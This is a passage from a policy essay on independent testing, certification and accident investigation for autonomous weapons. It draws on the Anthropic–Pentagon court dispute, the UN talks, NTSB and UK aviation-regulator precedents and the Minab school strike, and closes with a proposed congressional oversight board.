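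On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not need to find a bad motive, because that law required them to consider only what Anthropic did. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

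Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December, so the second designation still stands.

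Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Lin's ruling also left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and a government lawyer had said the Pentagon would finish removing Anthropic's products by the end of September. A supplier's refusal therefore restrains the Pentagon only while no acceptable competitor will take the work. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The prospect of such losses gives other suppliers a strong reason to keep quiet about any doubts they have about their own software.

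### What the UN talks agreed

Foreign governments do not depend on Pentagon contracts, but they can constrain the Pentagon's weapons only if it accepts common rules. The main talks on such rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

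On 5 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human judgement and control and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international law. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and omits design and development.

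Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to stress what the text lost, but the lost words do matter for testing. A state that promised reliable weapons would need test results to show that it had kept its promise. Traceability would help investigators work out why a weapon attacked the wrong boat. The text also no longer mentions design and development, the stage at which engineers can correct a fault most cheaply.

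The cuts could come late because earlier agreement was provisional. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, said that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

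In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". A majority of members wanted binding rules, but the decision required consensus.

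By late 2026, the talks had produced no binding standard for testing autonomous weapons. Many states must carry out Article 36 legal reviews, but each reviews only its own weapons.

### Neutrons and software

Even a strong treaty would be difficult to enforce. Nuclear inspectors can often measure what a treaty limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts from both countries could check the measurement against an objective standard.

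No comparable measurement exists for the behaviour of AI. Suppose two rival navies agreed that their drone boats would attack only after an officer had approved each target. Inspectors could board a boat and examine its gun, cameras and radio, but they would find the same equipment whether or not the software waited for approval. The boat's owner could also install different software an hour after the inspectors left.

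Giving inspectors the software would not solve the problem. They could read a simple rule that locks the gun until an officer responds, but they could not reliably predict a learned classifier's behaviour from its parameters. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for interpreting AI models do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. The owner would also have good reason to refuse to hand over the software, because a rival with a copy of the classifier could search for disguises that fool it.

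The navies could compare digital fingerprints, short codes that are calculated from a file and change if the file changes. A matching fingerprint could show that a boat carried the version inspectors had seen earlier, without revealing the software again. But inspectors would have to trust the device that read the fingerprint. A match would apply only to that boat on that day, and it would not show that the software was safe.

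States can more easily verify limits on things they can see, such as the number of armed boats in a strait or the areas those boats patrol. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits on weapons. Two navies might announce their patrol zones, explain how they test their boats and set up a hotline for accidents. Each could then see when the other's boats left their zone, but would still have to take the other's word that an officer had approved a shot.

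## Proposals for independent certification and investigation

No American body combines full access to an autonomous weapon's data, independence from the people who buy it, and the power to block its deployment. Two proposals address parts of this gap. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants outside institutions to oversee important algorithms from planning through accident investigation. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants makers and armed forces to prove that an autonomous weapon performs better than people before anyone uses it.

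### Zoning boards, bank examiners and crash investigators

Shneiderman (2016), in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*, proposed three forms of oversight for different stages of an algorithm's life. Before building an algorithm, its developers would submit an impact statement for outside review. In Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared this review to a zoning board's review of house plans. For the navy's drone boat, the statement would describe what the boat may attack and who else uses the strait. A reviewer who knew the strait could ask about skiffs without transponders before the company designed its software around transponder signals.

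Once an algorithm is in use, inspectors would monitor it continuously, much as the Federal Reserve monitors banks. Shneiderman would rotate the inspectors so that they are less likely to grow too friendly with the people they inspect. After a serious failure, a National Algorithms Safety Board would investigate, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. According to his lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), such a board's strength depends on its independence and its power to demand documents and testimony and enforce recommendations.

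Shneiderman gives several reasons why better engineering alone is not enough to ensure safety. Designers can be overconfident. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), he notes that the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed its automatic flight-control system could not fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual. Good advice is also easy to ignore. By 2021 there were more than 400 reports on responsible AI, but engineers cannot tell from general principles when they have done enough. Software contracts often protect developers from liability, which gives them less incentive to find out.

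These are good reasons to add institutions to technical methods, but the institutions would still depend on those methods for evidence. The zoning comparison is also weaker for machine learning, because a finished house closely follows its plans, while nobody can predict a trained classifier's behaviour from a design document. Early review could catch a dangerous purpose or a missing test condition, but not a classifier that confuses skiffs with attack craft.

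### What Shneiderman writes about weapons

Most of Shneiderman's examples are civilian, though Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* quotes him naming defence among the fields that need independent oversight. His 2020 paper lists Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns among the disasters caused by excessive autonomy. It also groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers, which have to act before a person can intervene. He wants such systems to be designed extremely carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use.

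A year later, in *Human Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), he wrote that "no weapons systems should be fully autonomous", even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong. He reasons that military responsibility runs through a chain of command. That position is hard to reconcile with the comparison to airbags, which work only if they deploy without waiting for permission. He also wants recorders in AI systems "from the hospital to the battlefield", so that investigators can study near misses as well as failures.

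By 2023, Shneiderman called a national algorithms board "an appealing notion" but thought it more realistic for existing agencies to build up their own investigators. *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (Shneiderman, 2023) adds accounting firms and insurers as possible overseers. Using an existing agency makes sense for medicines because the Food and Drug Administration does not sell the drugs it reviews. But the Pentagon, which oversees American weapons, also buys and uses them. Its operational test office is the nearest equivalent, but it has lost much of its staff and can seldom block a weapon. Insurers would not provide this oversight either, because armed forces do not normally insure themselves against wrongly attacking people.

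### Certifying a weapon instead of supervising each shot

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons usually demand "meaningful human control". In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings objects that nobody agrees what this means. It might require a person to launch the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or to watch it until impact with a chance to abort. Either way, that person may have to decide under great time pressure and with poor information.

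She gives two examples of people failing at this. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters that they had mistaken for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. One inquiry counted 130 human errors. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates and reviewers had missed the mistake. Other people had made the error days earlier, so the aircrew could not easily have corrected it.

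Cummings would therefore focus mainly on two certifications before the attack. In the first, a senior official would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. In the second, the weapon's makers and the armed forces would have to show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances, follows the rules of engagement and resists hacking. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. Weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019. She argues that if one ever does, armed forces will be obliged to use it.

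Her argument about the weakness of last-second supervision is persuasive. Patriot crews had authority over their weapon in 2003 and still shot down friendly aircraft. But certification cannot remove the need for judgement during the attack. Without a supervisor, the drone boat's software would have to detect that its target had surrendered or that a ferry had sailed into the line of fire, and a certifier would have to test whether it could. Until the software can make such judgements, a supervisor is still worth having as a second check, provided that testers have measured how many errors supervisors catch.

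### What a certifier would need to see

Cummings admits that engineers do not know how to test such systems for possible errors, which is the main difficulty with her proposal. Her standard of "better than human" also requires data on human performance, and no public record of crews' decisions to fire appears to exist.

A certifier may struggle to find out which weapons to examine. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked which programmes involved AI, it received no replies, although its own count was several hundred. A certifier would therefore need its own list of systems, as well as the same contractual rights to software and data that testers need.

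The certifier would also have to decide how long the evidence justifies using the weapon. Suppose the boat's trials support only the claim that it wrongly attacks in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. In a strait where it meets 200 fishing vessels a day, a five-day certificate would allow up to one wrongful attack on average, and a one-year certificate up to 73. Officials might reasonably refuse both, but doing the calculation would at least require them to state how much risk they were accepting.

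Porter and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly an enemy can learn to exploit a system compared with how quickly its owners can respond. If enemy crews need three weeks to find a new trick and the navy needs eight to correct and retest the software, the boat will be vulnerable to a known trick for most of its service. A certificate could set a maximum time for correcting and retesting.

Certifiers can also become too dependent on the companies they check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA needed Boeing's engineers because they understood the aircraft best, and a weapons certifier would need the manufacturers' engineers for the same reason.

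### Civil accident boards

The NTSB does not certify anything, so it can criticise a certificate without criticising its own work. It can only recommend changes. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. According to the Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, the board can compel witnesses to testify and demand documents, but the aviation industry usually cooperates voluntarily.

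Air accident investigation in the United States took decades to become independent. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the first American investigating body dates from the 1920s, but that the present one, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), did not emerge until the 1970s. The NTSB left the Department of Transportation in 1975, which made it freer to criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, a part of that department.

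The board can prompt safety changes even though it cannot order them, as it did after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Six weeks later, the board reported that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA already had data that showed this. The board called for a ban on some helicopter flights near the airport, and the government quickly agreed.

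The board investigated that collision because it involved a civilian aircraft. The board does not normally investigate purely military crashes, so it has little experience judging secret weapons.

Accident investigation depends heavily on recorded data. In March 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed in Colorado, killing all 25 people on board. The flight recorder had stored only five kinds of measurement, and the US National Transportation Safety Board could not find the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. The board did not conclude until 1999 that a rudder fault had probably caused the second crash, and it later changed its finding on the first. An investigator of autonomous weapons would face the same problem if an autonomous boat's log kept its speed and heading but not the sensor data its classifier received.

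Boards of this kind can be small. *Seventeen Months on the Chemical Safety Board*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar American board for chemical accidents that had about 50 employees and an $11 million budget. That board, too, can only make recommendations.

Investigation boards can also be fragile. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to study major computer break-ins, had no full-time staff to investigate free of industry or political influence and could not require companies to provide evidence, according to CyberScoop. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were studying Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Four months later President Donald Trump dismissed the vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board before his term ended. Establishing a board by law can make it harder to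 abolish, but may not stop the president from dismissing its members.

### Britain's regulator inside the ministry

Britain created a regulator for military aircraft after an accident that independent checks should have prevented. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe.

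The aircraft's safety case, a document much like an assurance case, was meant to find such dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it for the ministry's Nimrod project team, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. People at BAE Systems and in the project team assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and QinetiQ did not challenge the work as an independent adviser should have.

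The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010. It writes safety rules for military flying, certifies aircraft designs, audits the services and can restrict or suspend flying. It is part of the Ministry of Defence, so it can see secret information, but it does not report to the commanders who operate the aircraft. Senior officers also became personally accountable for the risks their aircraft pose.

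The army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone was a difficult early case. The army had hoped to use it from about 2010, but it was not cleared for general flight training until 2014. Five then crashed between 2014 and 2018. Certification had not prevented the first crash, but a published inquiry found that the drone's software had wrongly registered a landing and that the crew had overridden a protection that could have aborted the landing.

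Britain's military aviation regulator and the military's accident investigators have both belonged to the Defence Safety Authority since 2015. Investigators who find that the regulator approved an unsafe aircraft must therefore criticise another branch under the same head. The British model is still stronger than its American equivalents in that it combines full access with the power to stop an aircraft.

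### Judging nuclear weapons without exploding them

Nuclear weapons are a useful precedent because their owners have to judge them without full testing. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992. Every year since the mid-1990s, the directors of its three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of its nuclear forces have each assessed whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. The law requires two cabinet secretaries to pass these assessments unaltered to the president, who sends them to Congress.

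The assessors have access to almost everything, including classified designs and the results of more than 1,000 past explosions. They cannot withdraw a weapon, but they can report that it has a serious fault or that only an explosive test would settle a doubt. The laboratories also use teams of experts to challenge one another's conclusions. This matters because each laboratory otherwise assesses weapons it helped design.

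Outsiders can also check the work. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, reviewed the laboratories' research on whether the plutonium in ageing warheads would still work. It agreed that the plutonium in most types of warhead would last at least 100 years, much longer than earlier estimates. An unclassified summary of the review was made public. The finding weakened the case for quickly building a large new factory, even though the laboratories could have expected more work from it.

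Officials can still fail to act on expert advice for years. From the 1970s, engineers at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, warned that some older nuclear weapons carried by aircraft might not be safe in a fire. The Air Force kept one such type of missile on alert bombers until 1990. In 2019 JASON also complained that research on ageing plutonium had not received enough priority since JASON's earlier review.

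The nuclear system shows that scientists from outside the armed forces can examine the most sensitive secrets and send their conclusions to elected officials. The comparison with autonomous weapons has limits because, unlike plutonium, these weapons may behave differently once an enemy has studied them, and because nobody has an archive of 1,000 battles between drone boats and attack craft.

### The investigation of the Minab strike

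On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the target data still described it as a military site.

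The strike's planners had used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff prepare target lists. Maven supports human decisions and is not an autonomous weapon. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

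US Central Command carried out the strike on the Iranian school, and its commander ordered the investigation. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that a general from outside the command would lead it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it". Some Pentagon staff had known within hours of the strike that American forces were responsible. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) reports that by mid-March, news organisations had learned of a preliminary finding that the command had used outdated data.

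The official account was slower to appear. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials said in September that the main investigation had been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released the report. Choosing an outside general made the investigator more independent, but the Pentagon still controlled publication.

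United Nations bodies could publish findings about the strike but could not compel cooperation. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that, days after the strike, the UN human rights office said the forces responsible had to investigate it. In September, a separate UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's 18-page report is not binding. The mission could examine the damage and the law, but it had no power to demand Maven's logs or question the planners.

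The public therefore had several possible causes but no official judgement of their importance. In 2019 an analyst had noted changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Maven had helped cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials who describe these failures are anonymous and may have their own reasons for stressing some over others.

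Each cause needs a different fix. Palantir has added a function that rechecks intelligence about targets, which has reportedly caught some anomalies. That may be an improvement, but the same mistake could happen again if the main cause was the disconnected database or the missing reviewers.

The case also shows the limits of certifying only the weapon. Cummings used the Tomahawk as her example of reliable performance, and nothing in the public account suggests that either missile missed its assigned target. The failure came earlier, when people accepted the school as a military site, much as others had accepted the wrong building in Belgrade. An overseer could test that step by adding to a practice target list 50 sites known to have changed use and counting how many the staff remove.

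### A board for autonomous weapons

A workable American body would combine the NTSB's freedom to publish with the nuclear assessors' access to secrets. Congress could create it as a seven-member board with about 60 staff. The members would include specialists in weapons testing, software, human factors, the laws of war and accident investigation, as well as a former combat commander and someone who has investigated harm to civilians. No member could work for a weapons supplier in the five years before or after serving on the board.

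Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* recommends that bodies overseeing AI companies have irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and published reasons for their decisions. A board overseeing autonomous weapons needs similar protections. It would be safer in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, where neither the Secretary of Defense nor the president could easily dismiss its members.

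This location limits the board's powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. The board therefore could not license weapons. Instead, the law could forbid the Pentagon to field a new autonomous weapon until the board had reported to Congress or 60 days had passed, whichever came first. The board could then delay a weapon but not veto it, and the Pentagon would still make the decision and be accountable for it.

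The board would cover every weapon that can select its own targets, whatever its price and whether or not the Pentagon exempts it from senior review. It would also cover software that recommends targets, such as Maven. The board's staff would have security clearances and see raw test logs, software versions and failed runs. Congress could withhold fielding money from any programme that refused them access.

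For the drone boat, the navy would send the board a short plan before development, and the board's staff might reply that the trials need skiffs without transponders. Before fielding, the board would classify each main safety claim as supported, contradicted or unknown. Once the boat was in service, a sealed onboard recorder would record the boat's inputs and decisions, and inspectors would review a random sample of encounters every month.

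The navy may not know when the boat has sunk a fishing skiff, so the board should accept reports from fishing crews, aid groups and foreign governments, and compare them with the logs. It would publish the basic facts within 60 days and its conclusions within a year. The Pentagon could remove specific secrets but not change the conclusions, and the congressional defence committees would receive the full text. A separate team would investigate accidents so that nobody had to judge their own review.

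### Objections to the board

A weapons board would need access to classified information. Wheeler (2024), in testimony, argued that the cyber board should work only with unclassified information and that agencies should declassify whatever it needs. That rule suits a board whose main purpose is to publish lessons for companies. A weapons board that followed it would see almost nothing useful, because the most important logs have to stay classified to keep an enemy from learning how to defeat the weapon. The nuclear laboratories and JASON show that outsiders can handle such material. Secrecy would still make some public summaries too vague for outside engineers to check.

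Experts who understand machine learning, weapons and combat are scarce, and the board would compete for them with companies that pay far more. It could ease the shortage by borrowing scientists from universities and the nuclear laboratories for a year or two. It could also use suppliers' engineers the way the NTSB uses manufacturers' engineers, who help establish the facts of a crash but take no part in the analysis. With 60 staff, the board could still examine only a few weapons closely, and it should start with those most likely to be used near civilians.

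The capture of inspectors is harder to prevent than open interference. Inspectors who spend years with the same programme office may come to share its view of acceptable risk. Rotating inspectors, limiting the jobs they can take afterwards and publishing the reasons for decisions all reduce this danger. The board could also become too cautious, because the public may blame it for every accident but never for a base left undefended by delay. It should therefore publish the commander's estimate of the harm that delay could cause beside its own findings, without adjusting the findings to fit the estimate.

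Sixty days can be too long in a war, especially if the enemy changes its jammers every few weeks. The Secretary should be able to end the delay by personally signing an order and notifying Congress the same day. An order might cover 20 boats for 90 days and require their recorders to stay on. If the Secretary signed one for every weapon, the board's power to delay would have little effect, but Congress and the public could at least count the orders. Most of the board's work would not delay fielding, because monitoring and investigation happen afterward.

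Much of what went wrong with Patriot and Nimrod involved evidence that people already had and did not act on, so an independent board could help even though it cannot create battle data. This partly answers the most basic objection, which is that nobody has enough evidence to judge these weapons and a board would therefore know no more than the Pentagon. Where evidence is missing, the board can say so publicly, whereas a programme office under pressure to deliver has reason to call the weapon ready. If "unknown" is an allowed finding, the board also doesn't have to approve or reject a weapon when the evidence supports neither.

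The table compares the proposed board with existing bodies.

| Body | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | Can it delay or stop a system? | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed board | Congress creates and funds it; president appoints members from a list by congressional leaders | Raw logs, software and secret test data | Delay of up to 60 days; no veto | Yes, without specific secrets |
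| Operational test office | President appoints, Senate confirms; Pentagon budget | Pentagon test data, mainly for listed programmes | Can refuse test plans; full production of major programmes waits for its report | Reports to Congress; public access now restricted |
| Senior Pentagon reviewers | President appoints, Senate confirms; Pentagon budget | Mostly what the service submits | Yes, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | No regular public report |
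| GAO | President appoints its head from a congressional list; Congress pays | Pentagon records and officials' answers | No | Yes, without sensitive details |
| NTSB | President appoints, Senate confirms; Congress pays | Evidence from civil accidents, which it can compel | No | Yes |
| Military Aviation Authority | Ministry of Defence | Secret and technical data on military aircraft | Yes | Publishes its rules; sister branch publishes many crash inquiries |
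| Nuclear laboratory directors | Contractors that run the laboratories for the Department of Energy | Almost all weapons data | No | No; classified reports go to the president and Congress |
| Minab command investigation | Central Command | Military records and witnesses | No | Only if the Pentagon agrees |
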